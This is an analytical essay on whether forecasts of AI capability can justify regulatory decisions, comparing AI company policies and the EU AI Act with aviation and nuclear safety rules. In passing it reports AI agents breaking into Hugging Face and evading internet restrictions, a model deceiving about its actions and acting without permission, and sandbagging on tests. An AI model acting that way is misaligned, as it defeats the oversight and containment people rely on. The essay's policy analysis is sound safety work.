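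*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) covers a different risk, that further training will make an existing model misbehave. Before training, its method estimates the probability of each kind of failure from the training data, how often the model already misbehaves, and how often weaker models misbehaved after similar training. Leading AI models were not naturally good at making these predictions. A developer could use such a method to remove harmful data before training. However, it predicts how a model will tend to behave, so it could miss a dangerous capability in a model that behaves well.

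A brief search of the research literature and of OpenAI's statements about Astra found no forecast of a dangerous capability that a developer registered before training a model and checked afterwards, though one may exist. The nearest case comes from METR, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating outside human control. METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), in line with the trend. It concluded that the new model was indeed a low-risk, incremental improvement.

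This prediction was useful and seems to have held. But it applied only to incremental development, and METR could not decide whether the new model counted as incremental until the model existed. If the model had been dangerous, METR could have said that the change was not incremental. A stricter forecast would have set, before anyone saw the result, a maximum time horizon, a date, and a limit on extra training.

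OpenAI's public warnings about Astra came from testing the model itself. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a company post of 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI took 25 days to go from the first warning to that conclusion, even though it had the model and could run any test on it.

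## AI rules and company policies that act on forecasts

Rules that apply before an AI model exists mostly rely on how much computation the developer will use for training, which is easier to predict than dangerous capabilities. Where a capability forecast does count, the developer usually has to plan safeguards or run a test sooner, and a rough forecast may be good enough for that. Proposals from late 2026 would go further by letting authorities stop a training run.

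### The EU's computation threshold

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the wording of 27 July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", so a prediction can trigger this duty before the model exists.

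The prediction is simple arithmetic. The computation $C$ is the number of chips $N$ multiplied by their useful speed $r$ and the running time $t$:

$$C = N\,r\,t.$$

With 10,000 chips that each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, a 60-day run uses about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The run would cross the threshold after 29 days, but the developer could calculate that before starting it. The Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, similarly notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing resources in advance.

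The developer makes this prediction and must send the Commission the information behind it. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still put the model in the class. The developer can continue training without waiting for permission. A mistaken prediction also does little harm. If the developer abandons the run halfway, for example, the Commission has received a notification it didn't need.

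The Act's own prediction, that a model trained with this much computation will be highly capable, is less reliable. Developers keep getting better results from the same amount of pre-training, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it. The European Commission can therefore add models below the threshold to the class, based on factors such as capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the class.

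California's 2025 law on frontier AI similarly covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to use more than $10^{26}$ operations. But a company covered this early can still leave most of its risk assessment until later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European laws, applies its assessment process to models the company has deployed externally, and only in some cases to models it uses internally.

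### Forecasts in the EU code of practice

The *Code of Practice* that accompanies the AI Act calls for forecasts of capability as well as computation. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory has to create, implement and update a safety framework, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

In the framework, a company divides each serious risk into tiers and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, such as a 20 percent chance of reaching the next tier for hacking within six months and a 60 percent chance within a year. The company has to give its assumptions and explain how uncertain they are.

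If a company can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, the code requires it to take measures before it proceeds. The company makes the forecast itself and sends its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But the code doesn't limit how wrong a forecast may be, so a company whose last forecast was off by a year can revise its dates and continue.

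Signatories are still working out how to make these forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where signatories discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. Combining estimates would help if the companies make different mistakes, but much less if they all extend the same trends on the same benchmarks. METR's *Safety security framework*, a sample of the document the code calls for, has a section for current forecasts and another for future work on forecasting.

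The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) relies more on testing than on forecasts, and describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". A company chooses trigger points in advance, such as a date, an amount of training computation or a stage of development, and runs quick tests when it reaches them. A forecast can help it decide where to put those points. For example, if it expects a jump in hacking ability late in a training run, it can test more often towards the end. The scheduled tests may still detect a jump that the company did not expect.

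### Anthropic's checkpoints

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, used a fixed multiple of effective compute to decide when to test for dangerous capabilities. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. A model trained with twice the computation of its predecessor, using methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute.

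Anthropic's original policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. If a planned model would have 100 times the effective compute of the last one tested, Anthropic would have to stop and test it at 4, 16 and 64 times.

This schedule depended on a forecast that no model would go from safe to dangerous between two checkpoints. To make that more likely, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model that passed at one checkpoint should still be safe at the next, with a factor of 1.5 to spare. Nobody could be sure the buffer was large enough, because a task with many steps can become much easier for a model after a small drop in loss. With the scaling law and the exponent of 0.05 used earlier as an illustration, a fourfold increase cuts the loss above the floor by only about 7 percent.

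Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold figure but used it to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic first ran automated tests in the risky fields. The company could skip the comprehensive assessment if the model was not notably more capable than the last one fully assessed and had accumulated less than six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The comprehensive assessment included an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round.

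Under this policy, Anthropic could skip a full evaluation if it predicted that little had changed, much as a seat maker can skip a sled test for a small redesign. The prediction still drew on quick tests of the new model. Anthropic made the prediction, checked it and decided how to act on it.

In its original policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that promise for cases where the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy is built around a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for external review, and keeps the old safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from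 July, has the same structure.

A regular report can cover risks that a multiple of effective compute misses, such as a company giving an existing model more access to its internal systems. Outsiders can also notice a late report more easily than a secret training run that passes a multiple only the company can calculate. But reports on a fixed schedule don't become more frequent when training speeds up. Computation could increase greatly between two reports, and the company's tests of each new model would have to cover the time between them.

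### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing the most advanced reinforcement-learning runs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. This usually happens after pre-training, so a model already exists and people can test it between stages. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz didn't know whether the proposal would be enough but thought that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice.

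OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's process. A model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour, so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

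The evidence in such a safety case comes mainly from measurements of how the current model behaves, how easily monitors can detect its misbehaviour, and whether the isolation holds. The case also relies, less openly, on a capability forecast. OpenAI tests the isolation with models it already has, so it has to predict that the better model produced by the next stage of training won't escape either. A company can limit how far ahead it has to forecast by training in small steps and repeating the test after each.

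In August, while its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold, OpenAI carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess how its models behaved and to check its safeguards.

Behaviour is at least as hard to extrapolate as capability. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. The newer model was more deceptive about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI found this out by testing the trained model, and would have been wrong to assume that it would behave at least as well as its predecessor.

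### Proposals for permission before training

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for laws that would apply before training starts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted to slow development enough to keep it safe. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the details:

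- Developers would have to assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally and when they release it.
- A government body or an approved third party would test and audit models, and authorities could block release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one.
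- Authorities could stop training or deployment if a model's safeguards fell short of the standard for its level of capability.

Amodei's plan, as Mynavi News describes it, stops short of requiring a licence to train. The developer has to assess the risk, and the authority can block the training run. Under a licence, the developer would have to wait for approval, as a reactor company waits for its construction permit. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a licensing authority that can't decide holds up the run, while one that can only block runs lets it go ahead.

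The risk assessment would need some forecast of what the model will be able to do. The waiting period, which needs no forecast, gives people time to study a finished model before that model helps build its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period. It has also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then.

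OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, as a starting point for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would measure that level partly by perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ for an average loss of $L$ on each piece of text. If the loss falls from 1.50 to 1.45, perplexity falls from about 4.5 to 4.3.

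Developers can predict perplexity before training because it is another way of stating the loss that scaling laws forecast. But it is hard to compare between companies because it depends on how their software splits text. If a model's total loss on a passage is 150 and the software splits the passage into 100 pieces, the average loss is 1.5 and the perplexity is 4.5. With 150 pieces, the average is 1 and the perplexity is 2.7, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. A limit based on perplexity alone could miss much of what makes a model dangerous. OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations.

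#### The case for acting before training

The main argument for a check before training is that a model can do harm long before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and in September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late in both cases. Thieves could also steal a model as soon as it exists.

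Competition is another reason, because a company that delays a run for safety may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI argues that common standards would remove this disadvantage. Timing also affects how hard it is for a regulator to refuse permission. A developer refused before a run loses some planning work and perhaps the rent on idle computers. After the run, the developer has paid for it and has a product that customers want, so a regulator may find refusal as hard as it would with a finished reactor.

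#### The case against

The difficulty is that the authority has no finished model to test. Drug regulators also give an early permission, to begin human trials, but by then the drug exists and has been tested in the laboratory and in animals. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), found several reasons why drug-style approval fits advanced AI poorly even once a model has been trained.

One problem is that an AI product is hard to define. A pill has a fixed composition, but users can train a model further or connect it to new software, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software can matter. Regulators also may not know which harms to look for, let alone how likely they are. A flawed model can affect people who never chose to use it, and responsibility may be divided among the different companies that train, adapt and sell it. Carpenter and Ezell expect better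 tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to solve some of these problems, and they don't conclude that approval is impossible.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) was worried about writing detailed rules too soon. Nuclear operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments, but the study of AI risk was much less mature, and he thought it could easily take decades to catch up. In the meantime, he wanted companies to adopt rough safety commitments, then find and fix their faults, much as they develop their products. This is a good argument against fixing a particular forecasting method in law, but a less convincing one against letting an authority stop a dangerous run, because revising a policy afterwards doesn't help if the first mistake is a disaster.

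Asianet Newsable reports that critics of Amodei's September essay asked whether tighter regulation would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the rules. Small developers might struggle to pay for the forecasts and audits. A threshold that covers only the largest training runs would exempt most of them, but a new company trying to catch up with the leaders would still have to cross it.

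In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits but doubts that the assessments would be honest. He asks who would do the audits and who would decide whether a report is good enough. He doesn't see how to write reporting requirements that a determined company couldn't game, and says that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California law and another for its own use. Forecasts would be especially easy to game, because a company can choose optimistic assumptions and nobody can check the forecast against the real model until after the training run.

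AI companies have disagreed about how much power an authority should have. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results" of safety tests. OpenAI called that month for mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models but said the evaluators' role was "not to approve or block deployments", according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Some critics consider even a power to block too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

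The case for requiring permission before training is strongest where an authority can inspect things that already exist. It can check whether a data centre is secure, whether the training system is cut off from the internet, and whether the developer has a working way to stop the run. It can't inspect the future model's capabilities, and the security needed depends partly on them, so the authority can't avoid forecasts altogether. It could rely on them less by requiring strong security for every very large run and relaxing the requirement only after tests of the trained model.

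### Whether a favourable forecast can replace a test

Neither the AI Act nor its code of practice expressly lets a developer skip evaluating a trained model because a forecast was reassuring. The code allows a lighter process for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. But the developer has to support the comparison with benchmark results from the new model, so it can't qualify for the lighter process before training.

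Article 52(2) of the Act leaves more room for forecasts. A developer whose model meets the condition for systemic risk may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no such risk because of its specific characteristics. The notification can fall due before training ends, and Article 52(2) doesn't require the argument to include tests of a finished model. A developer could therefore submit a forecast, for instance that a very large model trained only on weather data will be unable to write computer code. (Such a model might be too narrow to count as general-purpose, in which case the developer wouldn't need the argument.) If the Commission accepted the argument, the model would not be classified as having systemic risk, and the developer would avoid the Act's duty to evaluate models in that class.

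This follows from the wording of the paragraph and isn't an established practice. The developer has to substantiate its argument, or the Commission must reject it. Even after accepting the argument, the Commission can designate the trained model as a systemic risk if it turns out to be more dangerous than the developer forecast. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer then has to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs new reasons.

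## Whether AI forecasts could meet the conditions of the aviation and nuclear cases

Aircraft makers and reactor companies have to meet a fairly consistent set of conditions before a regulator will rely on their models. AI developers could meet several of these with modest effort. The hardest to meet is the condition that tests cover the planned use, because the largest training run is always bigger than anything the developer has tested.

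| Case | Quantity predicted | Limit | Test data | Allowance for error | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft seats | Head injury score, spine load and others | 1,000 for the head, 1,500 lb for the spine | Sled tests of a similar seat | Ceilings of 890 and 1,430 lb, sometimes lowered for past under-prediction | Usually none for the modified seat |
| Wing strength | Load at which the wing fails | 1.5 times limit load | Samples, parts and, for a new design, normally a whole airframe | No set figure for the model's error | Load measurements in flight |
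| Simulated flight | Speeds, handling, air loads | Differs by flight rule | Wind tunnels and flights of the original aircraft | No agreed figure | The remaining test flights |
| Existing reactors | Cladding temperature, oxidation and hydrogen after a pipe break | 2,200 °F, 17%, 1% | Reduced-scale experiments | Prescribed pessimism, or a 95% probability | Reports of errors and changes |
| New reactor designs | The same quantities, with untried cooling systems | The same for water-cooled designs | Scaled-down facilities | Uncertainty smaller than the safety margin | Inspections and start-up tests |

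Eight conditions recur across these cases:

- a quantity that others can measure again, with a fixed limit
- tests that cover the range of use
- tolerances agreed before anyone knows the result
- an allowance for errors on the dangerous side
- a fixed configuration
- recalculation by someone independent
- a duty to report errors
- a physical test wherever the model isn't good enough

None of the aviation or nuclear cases clearly meets all eight conditions. The duty to report errors comes from the reactor rule. Engineers working on radomes still haven't settled how confident a company must be, and nobody tests a full-size reactor by breaking its main pipe. It would be unfair to demand more of AI forecasts than engineers manage, but any failure to meet a condition needs a reason.

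### A number that others can measure

A head injury score comes from a formula, so two laboratories with the same acceleration record get the same score. Most measures of AI capability are much less settled. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating. If a law set a limit of 100 hours, the counting method would determine whether Sol exceeded it.

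Measurements of loss are easier to repeat, because the same model gives practically the same loss on the same text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposes loss as a measure that all developers could share. On the company's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8. OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.7, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki wants developers to agree on a minimum loss and stay above it until they have better ways to monitor what AI systems do.

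It is unclear what would justify setting the limit at one loss rather than another. The reactor limits are at least meant to prevent a physical failure, brittle cladding, even if the figure of 17 percent may be wrong. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that recent capabilities would appear at the losses where they did. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists his concessions that the measure doesn't correspond to any task people care about and that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

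The unknown floor is a serious problem for a fixed limit. Suppose a developer cuts its loss from 0.76 to 0.68. That removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only 17 percent if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near the floor to bring larger jumps in capability, so the same cut could have a minor or an enormous effect on capability.

Loss may still be a better basis for rules than computation alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who argues for this on the grounds that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. But a regulator would need to connect a loss to a harm. Until someone does, developers can forecast a model's loss accurately without being able to say whether the model will be dangerous.

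### The same set-up, checked by someone else

A seat maker records its software version and validates again if the version changes. An AI developer can also freeze a model, but not the tools and prompts that users will build around it. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the model has used up this allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

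That approach is sensible, but somebody has to forecast the size of the allowance. OpenAI raised Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 25 percentage points just by changing two settings, so an allowance of ten points would have been too small. The approach also works badly for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them when the allowance runs out.

Recalculating an AI forecast could be easier than recalculating a reactor accident. An auditor who has the results of the small training runs can fit the curve again in seconds. To check that those results are real, the auditor could train a few of the smallest models from scratch, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the main run. The NRC set a precedent for such checks by a regulator when it ran its own reduced-scale experiments for the AP600.

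Auditors would also need a loss that they can measure themselves, unlike OpenAI's published figures. An evaluator inside the company could test the model on text that the evaluator keeps secret. Companies' software splits text into pieces differently, but dividing the total loss by the number of characters would avoid this problem. A 500-character passage with a total loss of 150 has a loss of 0.3 per character, whether the software splits it into 100 pieces or 150. The comparison still wouldn't be completely fair, since a company that trained mostly on code would do better on code.

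### Tests that cover the planned use

The FAA wants seat makers to extrapolate only to conditions similar to those in the validation tests. A forecast for the largest AI model yet fails that standard almost by definition, because the model is larger than any that could have been used to validate the forecast.

Reactor companies also extrapolate in size, and they can justify it by showing which physical effects stay in balance. An AI developer's closest equivalent is to keep everything except size the same: the model's design, the mix of training data and the training method. The developer can also limit how far it extrapolates. In the Pythia study, forecasts stayed accurate when the largest test model used at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation.

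Pre-training runs can come fairly close to this, and a series of them is a bit like a seat family. The later stages of training change more from one generation to the next. According to Mint, Pachocki expects AI to help find fundamentally better training methods as soon as 2027. If he is right, developers will have fewer comparable models to learn from when they most need good forecasts.

A forecasting record is also good evidence only if the developer made the past forecasts the same way it will make the next one. NRC staff faced a similar problem when they reviewed formulas for the point at which boiling suddenly becomes worse at cooling the fuel. Kaizer and colleagues describe a test with 25 heated rods, in which engineers raise the power until this happens. The formula gives a prediction for each of 1,728 places among the rods, but the experiment gives only one measured value, so the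 engineers have to decide which prediction to compare with it.

Engineers normally use the prediction for the place with the smallest calculated margin, even if a rod overheated first somewhere else, because in a working reactor nobody will know in advance where that will happen. The comparison may look worse than one using the prediction for the place where the rod overheated, but it shows how large the error will be in real use.

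AI researchers can easily choose a forecasting formula after seeing the results it is meant to predict, as the Pythia team did with its large model. A fair check would use only what the developer knew before the training run. It would also test forecasts across the same increase in computation, so a forecast for a model with 100 times more computation needs a record of earlier forecasts across a hundredfold gap.

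### Tolerances and an example with the seat rule

Agreeing on a tolerance beforehand is probably the easiest condition to meet. The developer writes down its forecast, the test it will use and how large an error would count as a failure, then gives the document to someone outside the company. OpenAI registered its GPT-4 coding forecasts before training finished, so the practice isn't new. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could keep these documents.

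The tolerance depends on how accurately anyone can measure the result. The FAA says that the required match shouldn't be stricter than the accuracy of the test data. METR's standard range for Sol, 5 to 40 hours, is so wide that few forecasts could clearly miss it.

An invented example shows how the seat rule might work for AI. Suppose that a regulator sets a threshold of 60 points on a test of hacking ability. A developer forecasts that its next model will score lower, and wants to skip the full test. When evaluators repeat the test on the same model, the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The FAA's method would then set the ceiling at

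$$60 - 1.645 \times 2 \approx 56.7.$$

The developer's previous forecast was 4 points too low, so the ceiling drops to 52.7. The developer can skip the test if it forecasts 50 but must run it if it forecasts 54, even though 54 is below the threshold.

If forecasts are consistently 4 points too low, the rule works well. A forecast of 50 then means an expected score of 54 and about a 0.1 percent chance of scoring 60 or more. A forecast of 54 means an expected score of 58 and about a 16 percent chance of reaching 60.

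The FAA also recommends that the baseline seat itself score below the ceiling. For an AI forecast, the previous model would need a score below 56.7. A developer whose last model scored 58 would have to test the next one regardless of the forecast. This seems right, because a family of models already close to the threshold is a poor candidate for reduced testing.

But forecasting errors usually vary. Suppose the developer's forecasts have been 4 points low on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points around that average. Combining this with the scatter in the test gives $\sqrt{2^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.4$, and the ceiling becomes

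$$60 - 1.645 \times 5.4 - 4 \approx 47.1.$$

Now even the forecast of 50 is too high. A developer with one past forecast can't estimate this variation at all, and one with three or four can only estimate it roughly. A seat maker can rely on a single comparison more safely because the modified seat closely resembles the one tested on the sled.

### New methods and unlisted capabilities

Suppose the developer forecasts 50, skips the test and trains the model with a new reinforcement-learning method. If the method adds 12 points, the model's expected score is 66, well over the threshold. The calculation did not account for the method's effect, because the deduction of 4 points came from models trained in the old way.

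A regulator could try to exclude such cases by requiring a full test after any significant change in training, as the FAA requires new sled tests when a company significantly changes how a seat passes its load to the floor. The regulator would then have to decide which training changes are significant. Thickening a seat leg is easy to tell apart from redesigning its joint, but a small change to how a developer rewards a model might have a large effect.

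A forecast of loss would miss a change like step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI noticed that GPT-4 could make good use of such reasoning, and later developed training methods to bring out the ability. Someone who had forecast GPT-4's loss perfectly would still have had little idea what later training could get from a similar model.

The calculation also covers only the capability that the test measures, so the hacking score won't show whether the model is dangerous in some other way. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for this list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. The company keeps a second list of risks that don't yet qualify, such as models that operate on their own for long periods.

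A threshold is useless without a measurement, so it makes sense to require that a risk be measurable. But a risk that nobody can measure can still be serious, and so can one that nobody thought of, as with the false alarms that Boeing left out of its MCAS simulator tests. Broad, open-ended testing of the finished model may find risks that nobody listed, which is a good reason to keep testing even when every forecast is reassuring.

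### Finding and reporting errors

AI developers have one advantage over reactor engineers. A reactor may run for 40 years without the pipe break that would test its accident model, but a developer can compare a forecast with the trained model within months. After a few generations of models, the developer could have a useful record of how accurate its forecasts have been.

A developer would need to report its forecasting record in full. Under the reactor rule, companies add up the sizes of their errors without letting them cancel. Suppose a developer's forecast was 6 points too low for hacking and 5 points too high for biology. The errors total 11 points, which shows that the method is poor at both, even though the average error is only half a point because the two nearly cancel. The EU's code of practice already calls for forecasts from companies, so asking them to publish how their previous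 forecasts turned out would be a small step.

When a prediction isn't good enough, the fallback is a test. Testing is easier for AI than for reactors, because a trained model is available and testers can run it many times. But testing an AI model can endanger other companies, unlike a sled test of an aircraft seat. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Developers therefore need strong containment when they test the models whose abilities they are least sure of.

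### Fitted formulas in reactor models

A more basic objection to the comparison is that AI has no governing equations, only curves that have fitted so far.

Defenders of AI forecasts can answer that reactor programs also depend on fitted curves, such as the boiling formulas. Kaizer and colleagues say that engineers don't fully understand the sudden loss of cooling, though one cause is probably that bubbles crowd together and keep water away from the metal. The formulas rely more on experiments than on basic physics, but the NRC still accepts them for setting plants' safety limits. A typical criterion is 95 percent probability, with 95 percent confidence, that the hottest rod stays below the transition. For boiling-water reactors, the usual criterion is that at least 99.9 percent of the rods stay below it.

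This partly answers the objection, because a regulator can accept a prediction without a full theory behind it if there are enough measurements. But the same NRC staff say companies shouldn't use these formulas outside the range of the data that validated them. They also check that the experiments used the same rod dimensions as the real fuel. An AI developer has no full-size sample of a model it hasn't trained.

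Reactor formulas also work inside a program that conserves mass and energy. If a formula overestimates how well the water cools the fuel, the program still can't calculate more boiling than the available heat allows. Nothing similar limits the error in a forecast of hacking ability. The comparison with reactor formulas therefore supports forecasts for models of familiar size and type much better than forecasts for a training run larger than any before it.

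### Adversaries and safety cases

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety engineering is the right field to copy. Aircraft and reactors are complicated, but engineers understand their parts and mostly have to manage the complexity. An AI system may be fairly simple except for one part that nobody understands well. It also faces adversaries, which can be the model itself or people who want to misuse it. Another researcher suggested guarding against a disloyal employee as a closer comparison.

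Adversaries are a particular problem for the statistics. The 59-run rule uses randomly drawn inputs, which is reasonable for accidents because nothing is searching for the worst combination. If one prompt in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a random sample of 59 prompts would contain no such prompt about 94 percent of the time, but an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works.

A model that deliberately underperforms on a test would also corrupt the forecasting record. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it among the risks that need more research. Suppose the forecast was 50 and the model could score 54 but deliberately scored 48. The developer would conclude that its forecast was 2 points too high and make no deduction next time, although the forecast was actually 4 points too low.

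People who favour safety cases accept that nobody can yet make a convincing one for a very powerful AI system. They think research could fill this gap in knowledge, and that requiring a safety case would give companies a reason to pay for that research. Shlegeris conceded that he had assumed developers would have to treat their models as adversaries. In theory, a safety case could show that they don't need to.

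The gap may be very large, though. One defender guessed that a developer could argue that the risk from a powerful but poorly understood system was as low as 1 to 5 percent, and called that level horrifying. In their example, Buhl and colleagues set a target of less than one chance in 10 million a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The two figures measure different things, but no plausible conversion would bring them close together.

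According to Buhl and colleagues, some engineers in older industries think safety cases create false confidence, and there is little hard evidence that they work, although most practitioners find them effective. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate about safety cases for AI "nascent". Political pressure is another worry. If a safety case only has to satisfy the regulator, a government that wants a model approved can push the regulator to accept it, which is harder to do with a fixed ceiling like the FAA's 890.

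Shlegeris's objection applies to some of the eight conditions more than others. Writing down a forecast in advance, freezing the set-up and reporting errors are useful with or without an adversary. A claim of 95 percent confidence is much less useful if an adversary is looking for cases in the other 5 percent.

### Choosing tests, replacing them and permitting training

AI forecasts are already good enough to help developers choose tests. The first draft of OpenAI's safety framework called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's early policy set the interval at a fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that the shorter interval might be safer because models had gained in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, over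 a fivefold increase in computation.

A capability that develops over a fivefold increase will pass at least one checkpoint if the developer tests at every fourfold increase, and at least two if it tests at every doubling. A capability that develops over a threefold increase could fall entirely between two fourfold checkpoints, but not between two doublings. A developer can also use a capability forecast to add tests where it expects a jump, which at worst leads to some unnecessary testing, while keeping the regular schedule in case the forecast is wrong.

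Replacing a test with a forecast is much harder to justify. A forecast might be enough for a smaller version of a fully tested model, built with the same training data and methods, which would be the closest match to a modified aircraft seat. For a new frontier model, the developer would be extrapolating beyond its data, and the saving would be small because automated tests cost little compared with the training run. Skipping the slower uplift studies would save more, but benchmark forecasts are least reliable for predicting what those studies measure.

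Deciding whether to permit training is different because the authority has to rely partly on a forecast. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability. If a company waited until training was finished to test a model with Critical capability, it would learn too late that the training run had needed safeguards.

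A construction permit handles this by separating building from operation. That works less well for AI because a partly trained model can already take harmful actions if it has tools and a way out of its isolation, whereas a reactor without fuel can't melt down. Before permitting training, the authority would therefore have to assume that the model might be more capable than forecast. It could require security suited to the top of the forecast range and tests at set points during the run. If a test result exceeded the forecast by more than the agreed tolerance, the developer would have to stop and make a new forecast.

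OpenAI's staged safety reviews have some of this structure. The company says it learned from the Hugging Face incident not to depend on isolation alone, and it now also monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools. These measures offer protection if a forecast is wrong, which a better forecasting curve would not.

### Adding precautions and waiving them

A forecast that leads a developer to add precautions needs much less proof than one that lets it drop them. Let $p$ be the probability that the model will be dangerous, $c$ the cost of the precautions and $H$ the harm they would prevent. The precautions are worthwhile if

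$$pH > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{H}.$$

Suppose the harm would cost 1,000 times as much as the precautions. The precautions are worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1 percent, so even a very rough forecast of between 1 and 30 percent is enough to justify them. To waive them, the developer has to show that the probability is below 0.1 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence from past results alone would take about 3,000 comparable models, none of them dangerous, which is far more frontier models than anyone has trained.

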